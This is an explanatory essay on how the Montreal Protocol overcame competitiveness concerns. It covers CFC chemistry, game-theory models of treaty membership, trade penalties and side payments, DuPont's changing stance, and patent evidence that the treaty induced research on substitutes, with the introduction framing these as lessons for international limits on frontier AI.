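# Why the Montreal Protocol overcame the competitiveness concerns that stalled climate agreements, and what carries over to limits on frontier AI

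## Competitiveness concerns and four ways a treaty can meet them

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer is a treaty under which governments phase out the industrial chemicals that thin the ozone layer, the region of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Negotiators adopted it on 16 September 1987, and every member state of the United Nations has since ratified it. It succeeded despite competitiveness concerns, which are fears that a country or firm that accepts a costly limit will lose markets, investment or power to rivals that do not. Such concerns have stalled many other agreements and have hampered those on greenhouse gases since the 1990s. They also affect proposals to limit frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because each government and company in the field can point to a rival that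 might carry on regardless.

### How CFCs destroy ozone, and what governments did about it

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, fluorine and chlorine that industry used from the 1930s as coolants in refrigerators, as propellants in spray cans and for blowing foam. They were attractive partly because they react with almost nothing. That stability also lets them survive the years it takes to drift up into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, which leaves ordinary oxygen and chlorine monoxide. When the chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom, the chlorine is freed again. A single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules this way before another reaction removes it from this cycle. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where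 it causes skin cancer and eye damage. CFCs mix through the whole atmosphere, so they do the same damage to the ozone layer whichever country releases them.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland hypothesized that CFCs destroy ozone in the stratosphere. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to share research and data but required no cuts. Two months later British scientists reported a drastic springtime loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole. Man-made chemicals are its primary cause (Wang, Solomon and colleagues, 2025, *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*). The 1987 Protocol required industrial countries to halve their CFC use by the late 1990s. That cut was not enough, so the parties (the states bound by the treaty) tightened it. In London in 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000, and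 in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

According to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the UN's World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the level of ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica has fallen by about a third since its peak around 2000, relative to the level before the ozone hole appeared. A 2022 scientific assessment projected that Antarctic ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2066. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). Its maximum ozone deficit was 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010. One gap in the treaty is that it doesn't restrict ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, on the assumption that only 0.5% of them escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues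 (2026) found emissions sharply at odds with that assumption.

### Lost sales, free rides and lost power

The phrase "competitiveness concern" covers several fears that need different remedies. Firms fear losing sales. If a costly rule binds a manufacturer in one country but not its foreign competitor, customers drift to the competitor, and in time factories move there too. The economist Scott Barrett wrote in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) that when a treaty binds only some countries, polluting industries gain an advantage in the countries outside it, and emissions there rise. Economists call this effect trade leakage. The country that acted loses business and part of the environmental benefit. Barrett counts worry about leakage among the reasons the United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty.

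A government can in principle remove this competitive disadvantage at its own border by taxing imports according to the emissions from making them and refunding its exporters the cost of complying with its rule. Domestic producers then compete on level terms at home and abroad. The right taxes and refunds are hard to calculate in practice, since two identical products can have very different emissions behind them. Barrett argues that free riding would remain even if a government got them right.

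A free rider is a country that benefits from other countries' restraint without restraining itself, whether or not it exports anything. If the rest of the world gives up CFCs, the ozone layer also recovers over the free rider, which has avoided the expense of giving them up. International law has a strong norm that states keep the treaties they join, but no norm that obliges them to join.

States may also fear for their power. International relations scholars use the term "relative gains" for a state's concern with how much it gains compared with a rival. A government with this concern can reject a deal that would make it richer if the deal would make its rival richer still and the rival might turn the difference into military or political advantage. Few governments would see losing a market in refrigerator coolant as a loss of power, but they may well see losing a lead in advanced weapons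 or AI that way. A border tax that protects domestic firms' sales would then do little to reassure them.

### Why treaties tend to be small or shallow

No world government can make a state join a treaty or stay in it, so a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that members must each find staying in better than leaving, and outsiders must find joining better than staying out. In both models in Barrett (1994), *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, when many countries share a resource, a treaty can do little to improve on what they would have done without one. Either a few countries make deep cuts, or many countries sign a treaty that requires little of them. Thirty years later, this result still holds in the standard models. Harstad (2024), *On International Cooperation*, a survey of the field, explains that in one common version at most three countries join, and that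 a less demanding treaty can attract more members.

In an example with ten identical countries, each country that complies with a limit pays 4 and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 1. A country that complies alone gets 1 − 4 = −3. However many others comply, complying still brings a country 1 and costs it 4, so no country complies and all get 0. If all ten had complied, each would have got 10 − 4 = 6.

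Now suppose some of the countries can form a treaty and decide together. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) works out a general version of this game, and its formula gives a treaty of five members, who each get 5 − 4 = 1. If one left, the other four would only break even by carrying on (4 − 4 = 0), so they would have no reason to continue. The treaty would collapse and the country that left would get 0 instead of 1, so no member gains by leaving. A sixth country has no reason to join, because it gets 5 without contributing and would get only 6 − 4 = 2 as a member.

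If all ten countries signed and threatened to tear up the treaty if anyone left, the threat would not be believable. After one country left, the other nine would still get 9 − 4 = 5 each, and they would lose that by tearing up the treaty. They would keep complying, and a country thinking of leaving can work this out beforehand. The threat is believable only when the treaty is so small that the remaining members would lose nothing by abandoning it.

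In general, the number of members the treaty keeps is the smallest whole number greater than the cost of complying divided by the benefit. The cost therefore determines both how many countries join and how much good they do by joining.

| Cost of complying | Members the treaty can hold | Total gain for the ten countries | Total gain if all ten complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 17 | 85 |
| 4 | 5 | 30 | 60 |
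| 9.5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

In the last row, every country joins, but full cooperation is worth almost nothing. Barrett concluded that the international system is worst at managing cooperation where the world needs it most. The model makes strong assumptions, namely that all countries are alike and that members can punish an outsider only by ceasing to comply themselves. Barrett acknowledged that a treaty might do better with other punishments, such as trade restrictions.

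### Changing the sums

A good substitute is the simplest remedy. If a new technology cuts the cost of complying from 4 to 0.8, a country acting alone gains 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so each country complies whatever the others do and the treaty hardly matters. If a mediocre substitute cuts the cost only to 1.5, still no country complies alone, and the treaty in the table shrinks from five members to two. This result depends on how threats work in the model and shouldn't be expected to hold exactly among real governments, but it is a reason not to assume that every fall in cost makes agreement easier.

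Accounts differ on where ozone sits on this scale, even within Barrett's own work. The 1998 paper puts the benefit of banning CFCs so far above the cost that every industrial country would have wanted a ban even if no other country adopted one. On that reading, the hard parts were bringing in poorer countries and keeping production from moving to them. The 2008 article grants that the starting conditions were unusually favourable, but adds that the problem looks easy only in hindsight.

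A trade penalty can make joining a treaty worthwhile for countries that would otherwise lose by complying. If complying again costs 4 and each member imposes a penalty of 0.5 on each outsider, joining costs a country 3 on balance but spares it 0.5 for every existing member. With three members, a country that joins loses 1.5 (−3 + 1.5). With six it breaks even, and with seven it gains 0.5 (−3 + 3.5). Six is therefore the tipping point. Above it, each new member adds to the pressure on the remaining countries until all ten have joined and no one is penalized. The standard example is the Montreal Protocol's ban on trade in CFCs with non-parties, the states outside the treaty.

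A world with no members is also stable, because the first country to join bears the cost of 3 and avoids no penalty. Someone has to get the membership from zero to seven. Heal and Kunreuther argue that climate negotiations may have this structure, and they use the term "tipping set" for a small group that can bring in everyone else by acting first. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, studied one solution, a treaty that takes effect only when enough countries have joined to pass the tipping point, so that no early member is left exposed. In their laboratory experiment, some groups needed a majority large enough to pass the tipping point before they could link trade to the common good, while in others any single player could force the link. The groups that needed a majority tried linkage less often, but they succeeded more often and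 did better overall.

The model's result also depends heavily on outsiders not retaliating. If each outsider in the ten-country example imposed the same 0.5 penalty on every member, joining would be worthwhile only once eight others had joined. The penalty must also be large enough. At 0.3 per member, even nine members could impose a total loss of only 2.7 on the last outsider, less than the 3 it saves by staying out. The example assumes that members lose nothing by imposing penalties, whereas in practice, as Barrett argued in 2008, harsher penalties tend to be less credible.

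The remaining way to change a country's incentives is to pay it. A side payment of 3.5 turns its loss of 3 into a gain of 0.5, and it joins. The nine others gain 1 each from its compliance, so they could split the payment and still be 5.5 better off in total. But none would pay 3.5 alone to get back 1, and each would rather the other eight paid. The same free-rider problem then arises over who funds the payments, which is why the ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund, created in 1990 to pay the agreed extra costs of developing countries, draws on rich countries according to a fixed scale. Payments and penalties also reinforce each other. If five members already impose the trade penalty, a sixth country is only 0.5 short of breaking even, so a payment slightly above 0.5 is enough, instead of one above 3.

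The calculations so far assume that a country cares only about its own total, but rivals also care about each other's. A country that complies alone at a cost of 4 loses 3 while its rival gains 1, so it falls behind by 4, the full cost of complying. With the cheap substitute, it gains 0.2 and its rival gains 1. A government will still refuse if it counts each unit of its rival's gain as even a quarter of a unit lost to itself. If both rivals comply, neither falls behind, so their main concern is whether the other side is really complying. Money or better technology only partly resolves that concern.

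Concentration, the last of the four levers, reduces the number of actors who must agree and be monitored, without changing their payoffs. If ten countries use a chemical but only three can make it, an agreement among those three cuts off the supply to all ten, and inspectors can count the output of a few plants instead of searching for the chemical in every refrigerator. In Barrett's model, however, even three countries can be too many for full cooperation. If complying costs each country only slightly more than the benefit it gets from its own compliance, two will find it worth continuing without the third, which can then free ride. A few large producers can also organise against a limit more easily than many small ones can. The advantage of concentration lasts only while the chemical remains hard for others to make, and a ban among existing producers increases the reward for learning how.

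## DuPont and the few companies that made CFCs

By the mid-1970s the American chemical company DuPont held more than half of US capacity for making CFCs and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a study of the company's strategy written with help from DuPont officials. Four other US firms made CFCs, and the main European producers included ICI in Britain, Atochem in France and Hoechst in Germany. These companies fought limits on CFCs for more than a decade. DuPont then came to support limits, in two steps, and by 1989 most of the others had followed.

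### The aerosol ban

After Molina and Rowland published their hypothesis in 1974, DuPont and other producers put $3–5 million into academic research, and DuPont urged Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for the results. A DuPont spokesman said that CFC-related industry contributed more than $8 billion a year to the US economy and employed over 200,000 Americans. In June 1975, DuPont promised in a New York Times advertisement to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. About two weeks later, a trade magazine quoted DuPont's chairman calling the theory "a science fiction tale". Greenpeace's critique of the company, *Du Pont*, sets the two statements side by side.

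The CFC industry was vulnerable to losing spray-can sales. In 1974 spray cans accounted for more than half of the CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two most common CFCs, that Americans used, according to McDonald (1989), in *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances*, a report for the US Department of Energy. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a maker of household products, announced it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. Other consumer brands did the same, which put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Regulation followed in March 1978, when three federal agencies ordered an end to "non-essential" CFC sprays, and from 15 October companies could no longer make CFCs for most aerosols. By then, CFC releases from aerosols had fallen from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon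 Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978).

Sweden and Canada also moved against CFC sprays, but the governments of the big European producers rejected the American approach, and ICI and Atochem went on selling CFCs for aerosols. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that DuPont and the other American makers lost 20% of the world market because of the US ban. Some of that loss must have come from worried shoppers avoiding the sprays, since much of the fall came before the ban took effect. American firms mostly lost buyers at home, who switched to other propellants or pumps, while their European rivals kept theirs. This was not typical trade leakage, because CFCs were cheap but expensive to ship, so companies made them near their buyers.

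The US plants were now too big for the remaining demand, and CFC prices stayed flat in real terms for more than a decade. The ozone layer didn't benefit much in the long run either. World output of the two main CFCs, as reported by producers, fell from about 813,000 tonnes in 1974 to under 600,000 in 1982, then climbed back to 806,000 by 1987 as demand grew in other countries and for other uses.

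In 1980 the EPA proposed to go further and freeze all US CFC production. DuPont helped set up the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a group of producers and users, to oppose the freeze. The threat of regulation soon faded because the Reagan administration had little interest in new environmental rules and the National Academy of Sciences cut its forecast of eventual ozone loss from 10–15% to 2–4%. DuPont then stopped funding its search for replacement chemicals. Richard Heckert, later its chairman, explained that substitutes could never compete while the cheaper CFCs remained on sale.

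### The decision of 1986

The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 revived the issue before anyone had established what caused it. By the spring of 1986 environmental groups were demanding immediate cuts, and EPA officials were saying publicly that only an 85% reduction would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. DuPont had also noticed from the industry's production figures that CFC use was growing again, because refrigeration, car air conditioning and foams had more than made up for the drop in aerosol use.

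In June 1986 Joe Steed, the environmental manager of DuPont's CFC division, and Mack McFarland, an atmospheric scientist on its staff, estimated how that growth would affect the ozone layer. They used models and assumptions close to those of a 1985 WMO assessment. Continued growth led to a significant loss of ozone in almost every scenario. They concluded that the world should hold production at its existing level, and senior management agreed.

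The prospect of regulation mattered as much. Steed and Kevin Fay, the Alliance's director, believed that strict American regulation was coming unless the industry acted first. A US-only rule would have repeated the aerosol ban, with American firms losing sales while European ones carried on. A worldwide limit would at least bind ICI and Atochem too. In 1980 DuPont would still have preferred no limit, but by 1986 it no longer thought that was possible, and its old concern about competitiveness became a reason to want a treaty. It also expected a treaty to be less strict than American regulation. DuPont wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition, while the EPA wanted ten. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, the company's support depended on assurances from US officials that no provision would favour the European producers.

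DuPont also had a commercial reason to favor a worldwide limit. CFC-11 and CFC-12 had earned thin margins since the late 1970s, and large customers expected discounts. DuPont projected that the substitutes would sell for 5 to 10 times as much. At five times the price, a fifth of the old volume brings in the same revenue, although the substitutes also cost more to make. They required complex processes and plants costing hundreds of millions of dollars, which would keep small competitors out. Most customers could bear the higher price because the coolant was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator or an air conditioner, but DuPont couldn't persuade them to pay it on its own while CFCs were still on the market. A worldwide limit would. DuPont and other producers understood that even a freeze would push customers to look for alternatives, since growing businesses don't want to depend on a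 material in capped supply.

DuPont let the Alliance announce its change of policy first, in September 1986, so that its customers would not feel abandoned. In its own position statement that month, DuPont said that current emissions posed no immediate hazard, but that it would be prudent to limit them worldwide because nobody knew what rate of growth was safe. It gave "trade and economic equity questions" as a reason why "only cooperative action among countries will be effective". It wanted any further US regulation to be consistent with an international agreement. It also said that, with the right incentives, industry could bring alternatives to market in volume in about five years.

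### A split between American and European producers

European companies feared that DuPont had made a technical breakthrough in substitutes and wanted governments to create a market for them by restricting CFCs. Early in 1987 their trade body reluctantly accepted a global limit, but only one high enough to allow some further growth. Atochem opposed the treaty until the negotiations ended.

The European producers had the most to lose from a cut. According to McDonald, the twelve countries of the European Community (EC), the forerunner of the European Union, made 372,000 tonnes of the two main CFCs in 1986, compared with 238,000 in the United States, and exported about 30% of it. The governments' proposals followed the interests of their firms. The United States and its allies proposed a worldwide ban on non-essential sprays, which they had already largely given up. The EC proposed a ban on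 new production capacity, which would have let its own plants keep increasing output for about twenty years. Burgess (1993), in *Ozone Diplomacy*, a student paper that relies heavily on the American negotiator Richard Benedick, reports that US plants had no such room to grow because they were running close to capacity. Maxwell and Briscoe describe the whole industry as having excess capacity, so the difference may have been smaller than Benedick remembered.

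Each side had reasonable arguments for its proposal. In *An Assessment of the Economic Costs of Alternative Regulatory Strategies*, a paper from Britain's trade department, Ambler (1986) argued that bans on particular uses force cuts where they may be expensive, whereas a cap on capacity or total use lets the market eliminate the least valuable uses first. Ambler added that rules that apply to fewer companies cost less to enforce. These arguments are economically sound, and they also served ICI's interests.

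The US and the EC also disagreed about whether to limit production or consumption. The EC wanted to limit production because there were few producers and many users. The Americans objected that this would give the EC the export trade. If European demand rose, EC firms could supply customers at home and cut off importing countries, which would then have a strong reason to stay outside the treaty and build their own plants. The negotiators agreed to limit consumption as well, defined as production plus imports minus exports to other parties. Exports to a non-party therefore counted against the exporting country's own consumption limit.

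The EC eventually agreed to a 50% cut, partly because its presidency passed from Britain to Belgium in January 1987. Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands and West Germany favoured strong controls, while Britain, France and Italy resisted them. By July, Belgium, Denmark and West Germany were steering the EC's position, and Benedick thought this probably decided the outcome. The cut was also easier for Europe than it looked. Aerosols still took 136,000 of the 259,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12 that the EC consumed in 1986, so removing them would have met the whole 50% target for those two chemicals. American firms had already made that cheap cut in 1978 and had to start with refrigeration and foams.

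### The reversal of March 1988

DuPont supported the 50% cut agreed in 1987 but didn't yet accept that the science justified more. In February 1988 three US senators asked it to stop making CFCs. Heckert refused on 4 March, writing that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists whose only industry member was McFarland, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7–3%, and by up to 6% in winter. McFarland and Steed at once recommended ending almost all production. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs entirely.

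The company took a risk. Its best substitute for refrigeration was at least five years from sale, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*, and a promising replacement for an electronics solvent had just proved highly toxic to laboratory animals. But one of its vice-presidents argued internally that if DuPont did not announce first, another producer would, and would take the credit. A manager at ICI was unimpressed, saying everyone had known for some time that these CFCs would go.

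### Why DuPont changed sides

Any explanation has to account for the timing. DuPont faced a threat of regulation three times and responded differently each time.

| | 1980 | September 1986 | March 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of ozone loss | Forecast of about 16% | Lower forecasts; ozone hole found, cause disputed | Measured loss of 1.7–3% over the northern hemisphere |
| Regulation in prospect | EPA plan to freeze US output | Talks on a worldwide treaty; EPA officials calling for an 85% cut | 50% cut already agreed; senators pressing for more |
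| DuPont's response | Organised opposition | Supported a worldwide limit | Promised to end production |

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont pursued its economic interest and used the treaty to improve a marginal business. Mostafa Tolba, who led the UN Environment Programme during the negotiations, thought the same and added that patents on CFCs had run out. DuPont officials denied that patents played any part. The profit motive explains well why DuPont wanted a worldwide rule and not just an American one, but it explains the timing less well. CFC margins were already poor in 1980, and DuPont published a list of workable alternatives that year, yet it fought regulation. Profit also explains DuPont's behavior in 1988 less well than in 1986. The Christian Science Monitor, in *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*, reported an EPA projection that the five US makers would gain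 about $7 billion as the treaty made CFCs scarce, and an analyst's estimate that DuPont's CFC profits had risen 50% in 1987. A company interested only in those gains had a reason to defend the 50% cut for as long as it could. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that, besides DuPont's profit motive, the treaty also needed the science and the political alarm over the ozone hole.

The political scientist Peter Haas gives scientists the leading part in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992). Drawing on more than thirty-five interviews, he describes an "epistemic community", a network of atmospheric scientists and like-minded officials who persuaded governments and firms to act. Haas argues that its most important success was influencing the United States and DuPont, because their decisions changed the situation for every other government and company. The events of March 1988 support this. DuPont had long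 objected that nobody had detected any ozone loss, and the panel removed that objection. McFarland, who had helped to write the report, took it straight to management. The argument is weaker for 1986. The forecasts that DuPont had resisted in 1980 were far worse than those it accepted six years later, and the company itself said in 1986 that models predicted no significant change in total ozone for several decades. Falkner, in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, adds that the 1988 report didn't require any particular policy. DuPont could have kept defending the Montreal cuts as a reasonable precaution, as most CFC users did.

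Fear of regulation is part of the explanation. Steed and Fay expected domestic rules in 1986, and by the summer of 1988 a bill to cut CFCs by 95% was before a Senate committee. But the EPA's head first called for going beyond the treaty to a full phase-out in September 1988, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *The Nation* (1988), six months after DuPont had done so. And the threat of regulation in 1980 had led only to a lobbying campaign. The difference is probably that in 1980 DuPont could expect to win, and could see no treaty that would bind its European competitors if it lost. By 1986 governments had signed the Vienna Convention and set a 1987 target for a binding protocol, so a worldwide rule was a practical alternative to an American one.

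According to Falkner, the companies that bought CFCs had little influence before 1987 and a lot afterwards. European aerosol makers hoped the chemical companies would supply a replacement, but a few brands began advertising "ozone friendly" cans and the rest soon switched to hydrocarbons, which the CFC producers had no special control over. Electronics firms, which had called CFC-113 essential for cleaning circuit boards, found other ways to clean them or stopped cleaning them altogether. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. Refrigerator and air-conditioning makers, who worked closely with the chemical companies, waited for them to supply substitutes, and their use of ozone-depleting chemicals kept rising until 1990. In 1993 American car makers were so far behind that the US government asked DuPont to keep making CFCs for an extra year. The producers'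 decisions explain why governments could agree to a phase-out, but how quickly each industry carried it out depended largely on the users. The electronics firms' switch also upset part of DuPont's plan, because they had been its most profitable remaining CFC customers.

Greenpeace argues that DuPont denied the problem, then delayed action until it was ready to dominate the market for replacements. The strongest evidence for this is that DuPont abandoned its research on substitutes in 1980. Falkner reports that the company had spent about $70 million on them in the late 1970s, and in 1986 it said that it needed about five more years. Had it continued the research, it might have had products ready around the time the ozone hole appeared. Heckert's defence was that substitutes had no market, but that was because there was no regulation, which DuPont was lobbying against. INSEAD, a business school,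 still asks its students in *DuPont's Choice* (2026) why the company didn't act in the early 1970s.

DuPont's later forecasts also look too gloomy. In January 1990 it testified that bringing the phase-out forward to July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, a catalogue of industry warnings. In October 1991 it moved its own deadline up to 1996 (Los Angeles Times, *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out*, 1991). New measurements had shown faster ozone loss in the meantime, so the earlier warning wasn't necessarily in bad faith. Delay and profit can both explain DuPont's conduct. It resisted limits while that worked, and once it expected them anyway, it pushed for limits that suited it. It later lobbied to protect its HCFCs, transitional substitutes that still do some harm to ozone, and the HFC business it built at the same time led to another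 long fight.

### What having few producers achieved

Because so few companies made CFCs, DuPont's change of mind mattered far more than one company's opinion usually does. The industry's opposition had depended on a united front, which broke when DuPont, the largest producer, defected. The same happened on a smaller scale in West Germany, which had only two CFC makers. Hoechst, which earned about 0.5% of its turnover from CFCs, announced in April 1989 that it would stop production by 1995, and Solvay adopted the same date. The West German government then made a 95% cut by 1995 national policy and pressed the rest of the EC to follow. CFCs were also a small part of DuPont's business, at 2% of its revenue in 1987, and a company can give up a product of that size without putting itself at risk. The small number of companies also made output easier to monitor and let thirteen producers pool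 their safety testing of the replacements.

Being few had also helped the companies oppose regulation. They paid for research, lobbied together and held off further American regulation for most of a decade. But producers in two blocs had opposite interests, which nearly halted the negotiations, and it took US pressure and a well-timed change in the EC presidency to persuade the Europeans. Most importantly, the companies couldn't control who else entered the business. CFC technology was fairly easy to obtain. When American producers said they would leave the market, Joseph McGuire of the Air Conditioning and Refrigeration Institute, a US trade association, expected others to fill the gap. Between 1986 and 1987, output of the two main CFCs grew by less than 2% in the EC and the United States, but by 36% among reporting companies elsewhere, from 139,000 to 189,000 tonnes. Taiwan made no CFCs,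 but in 1989 its Formosa Plastic Company was planning to start.

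## Substitutes for CFCs, and the pesticide that lacked them

New producers such as Formosa Plastic could make money from CFCs only while customers wanted them, so the treaty's prospects depended partly on what else those customers could buy. A common account is that customers already had good options by 1987. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote in 2007 that American manufacturers had begun moving to safe alternatives before the treaty, and the New York Times in 2002 attributed the treaty's success largely to substitutes that were "readily available". Benedick thought instead that the treaty pushed industry into work it had considered impossible two years earlier. If substitutes came first, governments can copy Montreal only where a cheap replacement already exists, but if the treaty produced them, a modest limit may be worth agreeing on before anyone knows how to meet a strict one.

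### Patents before and after 1987

The compounds that replaced CFCs were already known. A good substitute needs a structure close to that of the CFC it replaces, but with less chlorine. CFC-12 has two chlorine atoms. Swapping one for hydrogen gives HCFC-22, and swapping both gives HFC-32. Hydrogen makes the molecule break down more easily, so less of it reaches the stratosphere. Chemists had patented compounds of this kind since the 1930s, and factories already made HCFC-22 on a large scale. For most of the others, nobody yet knew how toxic they were, how to make them cheaply or how to adapt existing equipment to them. DuPont and others had dropped that research around 1981, when they expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs.

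In *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (2025), the economist Eugenie Dugoua measured when the work resumed by counting how often American patents and scientific articles mentioned 14 candidate substitutes. Twelve came from a 1988 report on how possible replacements would behave in the atmosphere, and two from histories of the negotiations. Chemicals go by many names (HCFC-22 has 39 others), so Dugoua collected them all and searched for them in the text of 2.6 million patents and 1.8 million articles. The search found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles that mentioned at least one substitute. Few date from before 1987, and patenting showed no upward trend until then. Afterwards the average substitute appeared in almost 30 more patents a year.

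That rise could have had other causes, such as a general growth in chemical research in the 1990s. To account for these, Dugoua compared the substitutes with hazardous air pollutants, which are toxic industrial chemicals, such as benzene and formaldehyde, that the treaty did not affect. The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the unaffected group from the change in the affected group and attributes the remainder to the event. Dugoua dropped pollutants that turned up far more often than the substitutes, then chose the 28 whose trends before 1987 were closest to those of the substitutes. Because the pollutants were selected for matching trends, the match is weak evidence that the two groups are comparable. Better evidence is that patents on the two groups fall into similar technical classes.

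By this measure, each substitute gained about 21 patents a year between 1988 and 1992 beyond the change in the pollutants, a rise of almost 400% from the pre-treaty average of 5.4. Articles rose by about 13 a year per substitute up to 1995, an increase of more than 500% from an average of 2.2. The increase becomes statistically significant in 1989 for patents and in 1990 for articles.

Many patents name several substitutes, and the first method counts such a patent once for each. Dugoua therefore also treated the 14 substitutes as a single chemical and compared it with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of pollutants that best reproduces the substitutes' record before the treaty. This gave smaller rises, of about 135% for patents and 180% for articles. The patent rise amounts to 84 extra patents a year, whereas the first method implies 294 extra mentions (21 × 14). The smaller estimate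 is probably the better guide to how much extra inventing took place, and it still means that patenting more than doubled. Its size is also plausible. Earlier researchers estimated that capping CFC output at its 1980 level would raise prices by 500–1,000%, and a 135% rise in patents in response is in line with how energy-saving patents respond to energy prices.

### The claim of a hidden breakthrough

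Patent records suggest that DuPont had not finished developing substitutes for CFCs before the Montreal Protocol was signed. European producers had suspected that it wanted a treaty because it already had them, and later writers have repeated the idea. Dugoua reasoned that a firm with finished inventions would have rushed to patent them once the treaty created a market, because several rivals were working on the same molecules and the first to file would own the process. Patent applications should then have jumped within months of September 1987, but they rose gradually, and DuPont and Allied, the two most active firms, applied for most of theirs after 1989. Both did file a few patents in the weeks after Montreal that later inventors cited heavily, so they probably had a head start on some processes.

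The number of firms doing the research is also evidence against a secret held by one or two companies. After 1987, 566 firms patented something that mentioned a substitute, and 87% of them had never done so before. These newcomers accounted for 43% of the patents.

Dugoua also considered whether worried consumers, rather than the treaty, had driven the research. Six of the 14 substitutes were used only where shoppers never see them, such as in large building chillers and the precision cleaning of components. Patents on almost all of these six rose sharply too. Consumer pressure is therefore an unlikely cause, although news of ozone loss could still have influenced firms by making them expect tougher rules.

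Dugoua explains that the estimates reflect the whole sequence of signature, ratification, later amendments and national laws, not just the 1987 agreement. By the time patenting had clearly risen, in 1989, the Ozone Trends Panel had reported measured losses and DuPont had promised to stop making CFCs. A firm that began research in 1988 had good reason to expect a complete ban rather than a 50% cut. The study is therefore strong evidence that research followed regulation, but weaker evidence that a 50% target alone would have prompted it.

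### How one cut made the next one cheaper

Dugoua does not claim that the first cuts were hard. In 1987, some reductions would cost almost nothing, because companies could recycle CFCs, use them more carefully or switch to a replacement that already worked. Further cuts would cost more, and nobody knew how much more. Governments agreed that year to roughly what industry thought it could manage in the time allowed, and rejected a full ban. The limit then prompted research that lowered the expected cost of deeper cuts, and in 1990 and 1992 governments accepted targets that had been out of reach in Montreal.

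This is how Dugoua reconciles the findings with Barrett's theory that countries sign large treaties only where cooperation adds little. Barrett's model treats the cost of cutting as fixed. If each cut makes the next one cheaper, a treaty that looks trivial when countries sign it can lead to a significant one.

In the ten-country example, cutting the cost of complying from 4 to 1.5 was not enough to make any country comply alone. The cut has a much larger effect when each member also imposes the trade penalty of 0.5 on each outsider. A country then gains from joining once two others have joined, rather than only after more than six have. Innovation and trade restrictions therefore work better together than alone, which fits Dugoua's view that the trade rules led to research by making the treaty binding.

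The aerosol bans of the 1970s suggest that not every first step leads companies to develop substitutes. The bans cut American CFC use substantially, yet patents on the 14 substitutes stayed flat for the next decade. They covered one use, for which companies already had pumps, roll-ons and other propellants, so they gave no one a reason to work on refrigerants. The Montreal limits applied to a country's total use of CFCs, so a refrigerator maker could see that its own supply would shrink, even if the first cuts fell on spray cans.

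### Substitution from one use to the next

Companies gave up CFCs faster when the replacement did not have to do the same physical job, as in spray cans, where the CFC only pushed out the contents. Medical inhalers were an exception because patients inhale the propellant. They kept an exemption while drug companies reformulated them, and the most cited patent in Dugoua's collection is for an asthma drug with HFC-134a as the propellant.

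Foam makers had a partial substitute right away in HCFC-22, which American regulators approved in 1988 for fast-food containers and grocery packaging. For other foams the industry developed HCFC-141b, and patents mentioning it rose from about 7 a year to 30. The electronics firms showed that solvent users often needed no new chemical. The US government had also expected savings from simpler measures, and EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) estimated the costs of conserving solvents better and recovering coolant from car air conditioners, as well as those of chemical replacements.

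Refrigeration was the hardest use of CFCs to replace. A refrigerant must boil and condense at the right pressures for the machine it runs in, and machines last for many years. HFC-134a, the leading candidate to replace CFC-12, worked at similar pressures, but no one had made it commercially. It also needed new oils, because it does not mix with the mineral oils used in existing compressors. Patents mentioning HFC-134a rose from about one a year before the treaty to about 30 a year by 1990, and patents on lubricants, rare in this field before 1987, became common.

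Many of the substitutes were stopgaps. HCFCs still destroy ozone, at 2–10% of the rate of CFCs (Gareau 2010, *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out*). Governments at first set only a non-binding phase-out date of 2040, which they brought forward to 2030 in 1992. HFCs don't deplete the ozone layer, but they warm the climate. Governments could agree quickly partly because they accepted imperfect substitutes and dealt with the problems later. Small producers fared badly, and the three smallest in America had all been sold by 1989 (Gareau 2010).

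Halons, the bromine compounds in fire extinguishers, are an exception. Because the alternatives were imperfect, the treaty's expert committee on halons could not agree on a full phase-out and at first proposed a 60% cut. Yet industrial countries stopped making halons by the end of 1993, before they stopped making CFCs and long before chemical replacements were fully on the market. Most halon had leaked or been released in tests and drills, so once crews stopped wasting it, the existing stock could cover real emergencies. A use without a substitute can therefore still be easy to limit if most of the consumption is unnecessary.

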